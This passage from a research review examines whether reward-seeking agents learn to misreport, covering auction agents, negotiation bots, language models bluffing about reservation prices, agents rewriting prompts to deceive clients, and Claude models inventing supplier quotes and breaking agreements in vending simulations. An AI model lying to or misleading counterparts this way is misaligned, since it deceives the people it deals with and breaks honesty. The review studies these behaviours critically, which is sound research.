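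First-price auctions lack this problem. When the users report values of 1 and 0.5, the first agent again learns to outbid the second, but now it pays its own bid, so it bids as low as it can while still winning. If it goes too low, the second agent starts winning and learns to bid higher. Both end up bidding close to 0.5. The first user wins and pays roughly what the other user reported, as in a second-price auction with truthful bids. A user with a value of 0.4 who reported 1 would win at about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time. Her best policy is to report her true value and let her agent lower the bid.

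Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for agents that rarely choose a bid that has done clearly worse on average than another, provided the overall distribution of bids stabilises. Minimising regret isn't enough to guarantee the result. For example, if two agents with values of 1 always bid the same amount as each other, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 a quarter of the time each, the winner pays about 0.46 on average, yet neither agent could have done better with any single fixed bid.

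### Why a loyal agent can be worth misleading

Kolumbus and Nisan explain in a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), that a user can gain from giving her agent a false report even when the agent minimises regret for her. The agent responds well to what its rivals do but ignores how its own behaviour changes what they learn. The user can take this effect into account when choosing what to report. Kolumbus and Nisan call the resulting game between users the meta-game. Each user chooses a report, and the agents' long-run behaviour determines the payoffs.

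Their example with two competing manufacturers shows how the gain from misreporting can disappear when both users misreport. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make, and the agent chooses how much to produce. The true cost is 1/2 for both, and honest reports earn each firm 1/36. If one firm reports 3/8, its agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms report 2/5, produce more than they would with honest reports, and earn only 1/50 each.

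Users can also both gain at the auctioneer's expense. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one. The higher bidder gets the top slot, the lower bidder gets the bottom slot, and each pays its own bid per click. Both users value a click at 1. An agent can always get the bottom slot for free by bidding zero.

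When both users report honestly, the agents keep trying to outbid each other by one step, so their bids rise together. When the bids reach about 0.5, the top slot is no longer worth the price, so one agent drops its bid to zero and the cycle starts again. The auctioneer receives 31% of the total value of the slots, slightly less than the 33% it would get in the standard equilibrium.

In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports 0.54. The second user's agent nearly always takes the bottom slot for almost nothing, and the first user's agent wins the top slot at an average bid of about 0.17. Together the users keep 8/9 of the value, and the auctioneer gets the rest. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

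The 89% figure depends on the second user understating their value, which gains them almost nothing. According to the formula that Kolumbus and Nisan fitted to their simulations, if the first user reports 2, the second gains only about 0.02 per auction by reporting 0.54 instead of the true value of 1. This gain shrinks towards zero as the first user's report rises. If the second user told the truth, the first would pay about 0.31 on average, and the auctioneer's share would fall from 31% to about 20% because of the first user's exaggeration alone. The rest of the fall requires the second user's understatement. The formula matches the simulations closely, but Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that the agents must behave this way.

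### How much a false report can gain

In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) gives a general expression for what a user can gain by misreporting to an agent. The agent is a fixed rule that turns each report into an action, and the rivals' behaviour is also held constant. Then

largest gain from misreporting = payoff of the best action that some report would produce − payoff of the action that the honest report produces

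The proof relies on the fact that the user can influence the outcome only through the report. Choosing a report therefore amounts to choosing among the actions that reports can produce, and honesty is best exactly when the honest report produces the best of these actions for the user. The agent might have a better action available that no report would trigger, but the user could not obtain it by lying.

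Dube applies the identity to an agent that bids whatever value its user reports. In a second-price auction, the honest report leads to the best bid, so the user gains nothing by lying. A user who reports honestly in a first-price auction earns nothing, but with a value of 0.8 and a rival bid uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the user gains 0.16 by reporting 0.4. This is the calculation from the start of the section, except that the user now shades the bid by misreporting the value to the agent.

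So the best report depends on the agent as well as the auction:

| What the agent does | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Bids the reported value | Report the truth | Report less than the truth |
| Learns by multiplicative weights | Exaggerate, if one's value is high enough to profit from winning | Report the truth |

A user can lose by mistaking one kind of agent for the other. If she reports 0.4 to an agent that already halves the value it is given, it bids 0.2, and her expected gain falls from 0.16 to 0.12.

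Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price result depends on the rival's behaviour changing. Dube presents the reversal they found as another case of the identity, but the identity holds rivals' behaviour fixed. When the user with a value of 0.4 reports it honestly, the agent of the user with a value of 0.5 learns to bid between 0.4 and 0.5. If those bids stayed the same, the first user could win only at a price above 0.4, so no report would gain her anything. She gains 0.13 by reporting 1 because the rival's agent then learns to bid differently.

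## Bargaining agents that hide what they want, from small networks to language models

The rules set the price in an auction, but in bargaining it depends partly on what each side believes about the other, and both sides can talk. A seller who would accept $50 earns more if the buyer thinks the seller's minimum is $80. Since 2017, researchers have studied whether agents that aim for good deals misstate what they want, and whether doing so helps them.

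### Two early experiments

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents that negotiate in English. Two parties divide a handful of books, hats and balls. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each party, but they value the individual items differently, and neither sees the other's values. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They then used REINFORCE to train it to raise its own score against a fixed copy of the imitation network. When both sides kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language. Before each message, some agents also drafted ten replies, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the reply with the highest average score.

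| Agent | Score against the frozen partner (partner's score) | Score against people (their score) | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 (5.5) | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 (4.2) | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Look-ahead | 7.3 (5.1) | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 (4.2) | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

Reward training helped a great deal against the frozen partner but not against people. Even the agent with both methods, which outscored its human partners, scored no higher with them than the imitation agent did. It tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

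Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent showed interest in items that were worth nothing to it and later gave them up as a concession. In their example, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. The agent first offered its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats and got them, scoring 10 points to the person's 6.

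Lewis and colleagues attribute this behaviour to reward. The people in the training conversations were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would rarely produce a deceptive message, even if one would score well. But they do not report how many such messages each type of agent sent, and their example comes from the agent that also looked ahead. That agent could have found the feint by simulating the conversation on the spot, without having learned it in training. The feint may also have gained it nothing, since an honest request for the two hats might have led to the same deal.

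Another tactic seems to depend on the frozen partner. The agent sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, these phrases usually came near the end, and the other person rarely kept negotiating after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent used them because they made the simulated partner more likely to accept. Real people found the tactic frustrating.

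Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, gave agents a similar task but no human language. The agents took turns, and in some runs they could send strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. In others they could see each other's proposed divisions, which were binding if accepted. The researchers compared selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, with agents trained on the sum of both rewards. They measured how much of the best possible joint reward each pair achieved:

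| Agents | No communication | Free symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Rewarded for the joint outcome | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The selfish agents gained nothing from the free symbols, and most of their messages consisted of a single symbol, so they were babbling rather than lying. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a similar negative result from 2019, but later experiments, including the circle experiments described earlier, did get agents with partly conflicting interests to communicate.

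The selfish agents did negotiate through visible proposals. Their opening demands were worth more than they finally got, by 0.24 for the agent that moved first and 0.18 for the other, on a scale where 1 is the most an agent could earn. An ambitious opening demand resembles a shaded bid and misleads only a listener who mistakes it for the least the agent would accept.

The starting vocabulary may explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. Lewis and colleagues' agents used English words that their partner already responded to, so a misleading request could work from the start of training. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents would first have had to develop a shared code, and neither side had much reason to help build one.

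### A buyer whose choices give it away

A buyer's choices can reveal what it wants. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a buyer whose first choice affects the prices it faces later. An apple and an orange lie at the ends of two corridors. The buyer walks to one of them and gains its value minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but not the values, and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one fruit and gains its value minus the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

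Each agent above the lowest level plans by simulating an opponent one level below it:

- The level −1 buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the distance.
- The level 0 seller assumes it faces that buyer and infers its values from its choice.
- The level 1 buyer anticipates this inference and chooses its first fruit with the later prices in mind.
- The level 2 seller knows that the buyer may be doing this and gives less weight to its choice.
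- The level 3 buyer plans around the level 2 seller.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9. A level −1 buyer takes the orange only if it values the orange at more than 9, so a seller who sees this choice can safely charge 9 for it. The table gives the payoffs for a buyer who values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, in a simplified version of the model where the buyer never chooses at random and the seller maximises expected revenue.

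| First choice | Gain from the first fruit | Later price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, seen by the level 0 seller | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple, seen by the level 0 seller | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Apple, seen by the level 2 seller | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Orange, unseen by the seller | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The buyer gains by first taking the apple, which it hardly likes. The level 2 seller knows that every level 1 buyer takes the apple at this distance, so the choice no longer misleads it. But the seller still can't tell which buyers prefer oranges, so the buyer keeps most of its gain. The buyer would do even better if the seller couldn't see its first choice, because it wouldn't have to give up a worthwhile first fruit to hide its preference.

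The full model, in which choices are partly random, shows the same pattern when one fruit is very close. Alon and colleagues also found subtler distortions at other distances. When the apple is 7 steps away, the level 1 buyer chooses it more than half the time only if its value is above about 7.5, rather than 7. The level 0 seller then underestimates how much the buyer likes apples and sets too low a price. The level 2 seller responds by raising the price of a chosen fruit less than proportionally with the distance the buyer walked. The level 3 buyer can do little more to mislead the seller and behaves much like the level 1 buyer.

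Alon and colleagues measure how much the buyer gives away by the mutual information between its values and its first choice, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(values; choice) = H(choice) − H(choice given values)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If all values between 0 and 10 are equally likely, the simplified level −1 buyer takes the nearby apple nine times in ten, so its choice has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Its values fully determine the choice, so the second term is zero and the mutual information is also about 0.47 bits. The level 1 buyer always takes the apple, so the mutual information is 0 bits. Mutual information is also lower for the level 1 buyer in the full model, particularly when one fruit is close.

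A fall in mutual information is evidence that the buyer is hiding what it wants, but not necessarily that it is giving a false impression. A buyer who always did the opposite of what it wanted would have high mutual information and still mislead a seller who took its choices at face value. Alon and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between how the buyer behaves and how the seller expects it to behave. This gap is large when a level 1 buyer meets a level 0 seller, and much smaller one step further up.

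These agents maximise reward by calculating the best choice from a model of the other side that their designers gave them, rather than by discovering deception through trial and error. That model can be wrong. In related simulations, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* found that overly cautious agents suspected a guileless partner of trickery and so lost reward.

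### Three reasons a language model might say something false

A language model can misreport a price in its first negotiation, which makes the cause harder to identify. The model may have been trained with its bargaining profit as the reward, it may have learned to bluff from the haggling in human-written text, or its prompt may have permitted lying.

A researcher can isolate the effect of reward training by running the same model with the same prompt before and after training, and the effect of instructions by changing the prompt while keeping the weights fixed. False statements that appear without either the training or the instructions are probably habits, though companies also train their models on rewards for other tasks before release, which may have shaped those habits.

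### Bluffing without training on the game

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still trade. The buyer's is always higher than the seller's, so both can gain from a deal. In every round, both sides send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they haven't traded after six rounds, both earn nothing.

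In some games, one side knew both reservation prices while the other knew only a range for its opponent's. A judge model, GPT-5.2, scored the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information. The five models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had average scores between 1.01 and 1.26. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a reservation price of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. A second judge, GLM 5.2, classed more statements as outright lies, so the line between lying and misleading depends on the judge.

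Despite these tactics, the informed side got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, compared with about half when both sides knew everything. Uninformed agents opened with tough prices, about two-thirds of which were beyond the other side's true limit. Informed agents opened more softly and made larger concessions than they did when both sides were informed.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also reran the games with GPT-5.2 without messages, so that each side saw only the other's prices. This roughly halved the advantage of uninformed buyers, so informed sellers did better without messages than they had with their misleading ones. Informed buyers did about as well either way. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the misleading statements, because it removed both sides' messages and nobody ran a version in which the informed side had to tell the truth.

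Other evidence links lying to slightly better deals. *PieArena* (2026) analyses 3,270 negotiations between language models that ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. Each additional lie per message, relative to the other side, went with a share of the gains 3.2 percentage points higher. A typical difference in lying between the two sides (one standard deviation) corresponds to about 1.9 points. A typical advantage in reputation score went with a share about 1.8 points lower. These are correlations, and a model that bargains hard may both lie more and win more. The analysis also excludes failed negotiations, so it would miss any lies that drove the other side away.

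### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models compete for contracts and revise their strategies afterwards. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly meet both conditions. GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only the bidders' statements and can't check them.

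GPT-4o also audits the sessions by comparing each statement with the bidder's private profile. Ying and colleagues report the share of sessions with at least one false claim, the average number of false claims per session, and the share of turns that contain a false claim. Two human experts checked 50 sessions and mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which turns were deceptive.

After a five-round session, the agent learns the result, reflects on why it won or lost, and rewrites its instructions. It does this only once, and its weights never change. The table gives the results when the original prompt told the agent to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, and neither allowed nor forbade deception.

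| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before → after | False claims per session, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 6% → 48% |
| Grok-4 | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 4% → 36% |

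Ying and colleagues conclude that competition gradually makes agents more deceptive and that deception helps them win. But the agents already made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before making any revisions. The revisions raised this share by only 4 to 8 percentage points, while win rates multiplied. Better persuasion or a better choice of claims could explain more of the improvement than increased lying.

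The initial win rates are also hard to interpret. They come from contests in which each bidder sends one message. The client is instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet the win rates reported for the two positions average about 10% between them when deception is allowed, and less when the prompt doesn't mention deception. Most contests therefore had no recorded winner. In contests with several rounds, the two rates add up to 100%, and some bidders won most of the time without any rewriting.

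The share of deceptive turns has a similar problem. When each bidder sends only one message, this share should equal the share of deceptive sessions, but for Qwen3-Max the figures are 52% of turns and 88% of sessions. The reported rise to 68% after rewriting may therefore not reflect a change in behaviour.

Ying and colleagues also tried steering the rewriting in ten of the scenarios, starting from a prompt that allowed deception. One version encouraged agents to deceive, and another told them not to lie, since being caught would ruin their reputation. Kimi-K2 won 90% of contests after the encouragement to deceive, but Gemini won every contest after the advice to be honest. Strategies from the encouragement to deceive transferred better to new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen3-Max won every new scenario with them, whereas Qwen3-Max won only 67% with a strategy from the advice to be honest.

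The supposedly honest agents weren't truthful, though. Deceptive turns fell to around 40%, but Gemini and Kimi-K2 still averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that received neither kind of advice. Ying and colleagues call this greater rhetorical intensity, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. None of the comparisons includes a bidder that reports its costs and deadlines accurately, so they can't show how much the agents gain from lying.

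The false claims seem to be more than mistakes. In a separate analysis of three models, agents that had rewritten their instructions without guidance acknowledged every false claim the auditor had found. After being encouraged to deceive, Gemini acknowledged only 67% of its false claims and Qwen3-Max 70%.

Prompts that told agents they could misrepresent their costs and abilities also increased lying. In tests by Ying and colleagues, they raised the share of sessions with a false claim by 4 to 8 percentage points even before any rewriting, about as much as rewriting did. Win rates in the one-message contests hardly changed. Neither the prompts nor rewriting accounts for most of the lying, so the most likely explanation is habit, with some contribution from scenarios in which no honest bid meets the client's demands.

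Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies can't displace once it is common. A single revision can't establish that deception is stable in this sense. The client also keeps no memory of earlier contracts and never finds out that a website will be a week late, so it can't become more sceptical.

### What traders say in public and in private

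Traders can also profit from information that others lack. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) set up prediction markets in which three language models trade a security that pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if no. Each trader has part of the information needed to answer the question, and together they have all of it. They trade in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Each trader writes a private note that it sees again on its next turn, and in half of the market designs it can also post a public comment.

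Allowing comments had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final price or on the traders' profits, even though the price could have moved straight to the correct value if the traders had told each other what they knew. Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, and the note was longer in 94% of cases. Galanis treats this gap as a sign that traders withhold information, though a trader may also need more words to explain a trade than to comment on it.

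For a more direct measure, Gemini 3 Flash classified each public comment by whether it revealed the trader's private signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. Honesty rose and fell repeatedly across rounds. After adjusting for other differences between markets, the odds of withholding or lying were about half as high in round 3 as in round 1. They rose in rounds 4 and 5, fell in round 6, rose in rounds 7 and 8, and fell in round 9.

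At first sight, this looks like planning. A trader with more trades to make may profit from hiding information from others, but after its last trade it loses nothing by telling the truth. Since markets can last three, six or nine rounds, traders seem to become more honest near the end.

However, honesty also increased in rounds 3 and 6 of nine-round markets, when every trader still had another turn. The traders who went first and second showed little or no increase in honesty on their last turns. For example, the first trader in a six-round market makes its last trade in round 4 and could safely reveal its signal then. Galanis concludes that the models respond to rounds that could be the last in a market, rather than work out when their own trading ends. The third trader always trades in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so its position could also explain the pattern.

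Telling traders to maximise their profits over all rounds, rather than only the current one, had no significant effect on whether they revealed their signals. But when Galanis gave traders in a later set of markets a summary of the earlier results, including the finding that comments didn't affect accuracy, the odds of withholding or lying more than doubled. None of these models was trained on its trading profits, so they can't have learned the sawtooth pattern from repeated rewards in this market.

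### Invented quotes in simulated businesses

Longer simulations give models more opportunities to misstate facts. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists tasks that include managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial.

According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs had seen very similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics. According to an unsigned post on Claude World, Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them, at more than 500 units a month, although it had also ordered from competitors. It got a 40% price cut, and it also quoted rival prices for crisps that appeared nowhere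 in the simulation's data.

Futurism reports that in a version of the simulation with several competing businesses, Claude deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. In a summer 2026 contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says that Opus 5 lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements, far more than the others. It also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Breaking a promise to keep prices up differs from misreporting a private fact, although both can mislead a rival.

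The 40% discount that followed the false quote suggests that the lie helped, but the supplier might have given some discount to an honest customer who bargained hard. The final balances don't show whether lying helped either, because Opus 5 differs from its rivals in much more than honesty. A better test would repeat the same negotiation with the same model, with and without the invented quote. The simulation measures finished models and doesn't train them, so they must have already had these tactics or worked them out during the run.

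### Training a model's weights on its profits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues test most directly whether reward causes misreporting. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to bargain for its own profit. In each scenario, the model played the same role 16 times against an untrained copy of itself. The training ranked these attempts by profit and made the words and prices of the better attempts more likely. The reward did not measure honesty, and the prompts were the same before and after training.

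The researchers trained buyers and sellers separately, using two versions of the method, GRPO and CISPO. The table shows the changes when the trained side knew both reservation prices and the untrained side did not.

| Trained side | Change in price, as a share of the gap between reservation prices | Change in honesty score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
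| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

If the seller would accept as little as $1.50 and the buyer would pay as much as $2.50, the trained buyer would pay about 45 cents less than the untrained one. Trained sellers closed fewer deals, but their average profit rose. Training shifted prices in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000, and honesty fell at every price level according to both judges.

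Reward training clearly changed how these models bargained, and the judges rated the new bargaining as less honest. But the judges read the whole exchange, including the prices, so some of the drop in honesty ratings may come from tougher prices rather than false statements. In one example, from a model trained in both roles, the messages before and after training were almost identical pleasantries, and only the prices had become more extreme.

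When the messages were removed, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. Trained sellers still got high prices, but the share of games that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The messages evidently helped persuade the other side, although this test can't separate the effect of false claims from that of honest persuasion.

The trained seller also profited from a weakness in the buyer that has little to do with deception. After CISPO training, the average price was slightly above the untrained buyer's reservation price, so the buyer lost money on average. A buyer has access to its own reservation price, and no false claim about the seller's costs can make it worthwhile to pay more, so a more competent buyer would have refused.

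*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, using its economic gains as the reward. The model's bargaining developed in four phases, from naive offers to sophisticated persuasion, and it captured more than twice the share of the gains from trade that far larger models did, including GPT-5.4. It also did well against stronger opponents that it hadn't met in training. These results measure profit and don't show whether the persuasion relied on false claims.

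Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself, so that the buyer improved along with the seller. Prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split, and fewer games ended in a deal. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

The seller could still gain against a buyer that had trained too. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's average profit rose by 0.15 of the available gains and the buyer's fell by 0.22. But the two roles shared weights, so they did not learn independently. A buyer trained separately to resist this seller might have done better.

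## What happens to the gain when the listener keeps learning

Most of the bargaining agents in the previous section faced an opponent that could not learn from being misled. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained one agent to exploit a team whose behaviour was fixed, then let the team learn again to see what changed.

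### One self-interested agent in a team

In the main task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles in two-fifths of its cells. An agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited. It sees nearby obstacles and the cells it has visited, but it can learn where its teammates have been only from messages. Each message is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from what the sender sees.

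The second task is similar, except that only the right half of the grid gives rewards and a single gap leads into it. In the third, 16 agents move around a small warehouse where no two can occupy the same cell. Over 50 time steps, each agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at its own goal.

The experiment had three stages:

1. All the agents trained as a team, on the sum of their rewards.
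2. Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one of them with an agent that trained only on its own reward, while the rest of the team stayed frozen. They ran this stage both with and without messages from the new agent.
3. The team trained again, with the self-interested agent still present.

The table gives the average return per episode.

| Task | Agent | Frozen team, agent silent | Frozen team, agent sends messages | Adapted team, agent sends messages |
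|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Self-interested | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Each teammate | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Each teammate | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | Self-interested | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Each teammate | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Against the frozen team, messages more than doubled the agent's return in two tasks and more than tripled it in the third. Once the team had adapted, the agent earned less in every task than it had by staying silent in the second stage.

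In the coverage tasks, the agent's gain came almost entirely from its teammates' returns. Of about 346 cells, the six agents together covered about 332 with the agent's messages and 339 without them. In path planning, the teammates lost far more than the agent gained. The agent spent about 20 more time steps at its goal, while its 15 teammates together spent nearly 290 fewer at theirs.

Blumenkamp and Prorok did not test a self-interested agent that had to report honestly, so the truthful baseline is missing. An equal share of the cells, about 56 each, gives a rough idea of it. By that standard the agent nearly doubled its return by misleading a frozen team, and fell well short once the team had adapted. (The study reports 67.1 per agent for the original team, but six agents at that rate would cover more cells than the grid has. The figure probably comes from dividing the total by five.)

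The fall to 32.9 doesn't prove that the messages ended up hurting their sender, because the adapted team may also have become better at reaching new cells first. The table has no figure for a silent agent against that team, so the two effects can't be separated. Blumenkamp and Prorok's graphs show that the agent's messages no longer harm the adapted team. But Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work, so the self-interested agent couldn't learn a new way to mislead the team after it adapted.

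### Decoding the messages

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the honest team to find out what the self-interested agent was telling its teammates. The decoder learned to reconstruct a member's map of visited cells from its message or, in the warehouse, the location of its goal. They then ran the self-interested agent's messages through the same decoder, which decoded each one as if an honest team member had sent it.

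In one set of examples, reconstructions from the team's messages had a mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) of 0.82 for coverage, 0.66 for split coverage and 1.00 for path planning. Reconstructions from the self-interested agent's messages scored 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32 on the same tasks, and showed false maps and false goals.

A second decoder read the output of the network that combines a teammate's own information with the messages, and pictured the teammate's estimate of where the whole team had been. When the self-interested agent could send messages, the score for these pictures fell from 0.84 to 0.38 in the coverage task and from 0.93 to 0.42 in split coverage. The messages therefore changed the listeners' estimates.

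Low scores alone don't show whether the agent was lying purposefully or sending noise. Random numbers would also decode badly, and they might disrupt a team that had learned to rely on every message. Nobody compared the agent's messages with random ones, so the agent may have steered its teammates away from particular cells or merely confused them. A different control shows that competition matters. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put the agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other, its messages could still cross the wall, but they made no difference to anyone's return.

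### Training through the teammates' networks

The self-interested agent had an advantage that independent learners lack. Its training moved its parameters, θₙ, in the direction

Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ) × Aₙ

Here πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability that agent j makes the move it made, ∇ measures how that probability responds to a small change in θₙ, and Aₙ is how much better the self-interested agent did than expected. The sum includes every teammate. For each one, the training program works out how a slightly different message would have changed the teammate's move, then makes the moves that helped the self-interested agent more likely.

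This calculation requires access to the teammates' networks, whereas the Q-learning factory from earlier sections learns only from its own payoffs. The experiment shows that profitable false messages existed and that a training program with this access could find them, but it is little guide to how often an independent learner would. The selfish negotiators that Cao and colleagues trained without this access got no benefit from free messages.

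### Singling out the liar

Blumenkamp and Prorok's network sums or averages the messages from an agent's neighbours, so the agent isn't told who sent what. The team still recovered when it kept learning. The self-interested agent's messages may have looked different enough from honest ones for the network to filter them out. The team may also have changed how it encodes messages, while the self-interested agent kept using the old encoding.

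A study of a similar problem, *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020), gives agents an explicit filter that weights messages by how trustworthy they appear. In one set of results with six agents, a "naive" liar earned 15.7 without the filter and 8.6 with it. The filter also raised each honest agent's return from 5.8 to 11.3, close to the 11.7 it earned when nobody lied. But it barely affected an "omniscient" liar, which earned 15.4 without the filter and 15.1 with it. In a second set of results, the filter cut the naive liar's return from 43.1 to 13.6, but the omniscient liar's only from 34.7 to 31.0. The study suggests also looking at an agent's past messages and comparing what it claims to see with what it does.

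Designers can also train suspicion directly. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents play a game with a hidden impostor. They learn to interpret the discussion by using it to predict who the impostor is, and then they vote on whom to remove.

### Robots that drew others away from food

In two studies of simulated robots, senders and receivers evolved together over 500 generations through artificial selection, not reinforcement learning. A robot's genes fixed the connections in its small neural network, and the robot learned nothing during its life. The simulation copied the genes of the best foragers into the next generation, with random mutations.

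In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place.

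When the robots in a group were unrelated and the simulation selected the best individuals, they evolved to shine their blue lights far from the food. Other robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of the 20 populations. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction began in early generations, when robots flashed at random but gathered at the food, so blue light was brightest there and worth following. Later robots could exploit the attraction by flashing elsewhere. In the other three treatments, where robots were genetically identical or the simulation selected whole groups, they evolved useful signals.

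Groups of deceptive robots found less food than groups whose blue lights Floreano and colleagues had disabled. Each robot might gain by drawing rivals away, but when all of them did it, the average robot did worse than if none could signal. The robots' attraction to blue light also weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if the receivers were slowly adapting.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this adaptation more closely. They measured how well the direction of blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The measure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and dropped sharply as robots evolved to keep their lights off near the food. The robots' attraction to blue light began to fall about 20 generations later. The robots mostly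 withheld information rather than giving a false signal.

The robots' light always gave some information about the food, and robots never entirely stopped being attracted to the light. Mitri and colleagues explain that as fewer robots follow the light, a robot loses less by shining near food, so selection against doing so weakens. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. A learning sender would likewise gain less from better concealment as its receiver responded less to its signals.

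### Leaving the receiver just better off

In the coverage task, teammates of Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent each covered 45.6 cells with its messages and 58.6 without them, so a team that could learn would have had good reason to stop responding to the messages. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a sender under a constraint that rules out giving listeners such a reason.

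One of their tests is a standard example from economics. A professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong. A company gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and otherwise gets nothing. The professor gains 1 for every student hired. With 300 students, the possible outcomes include these:

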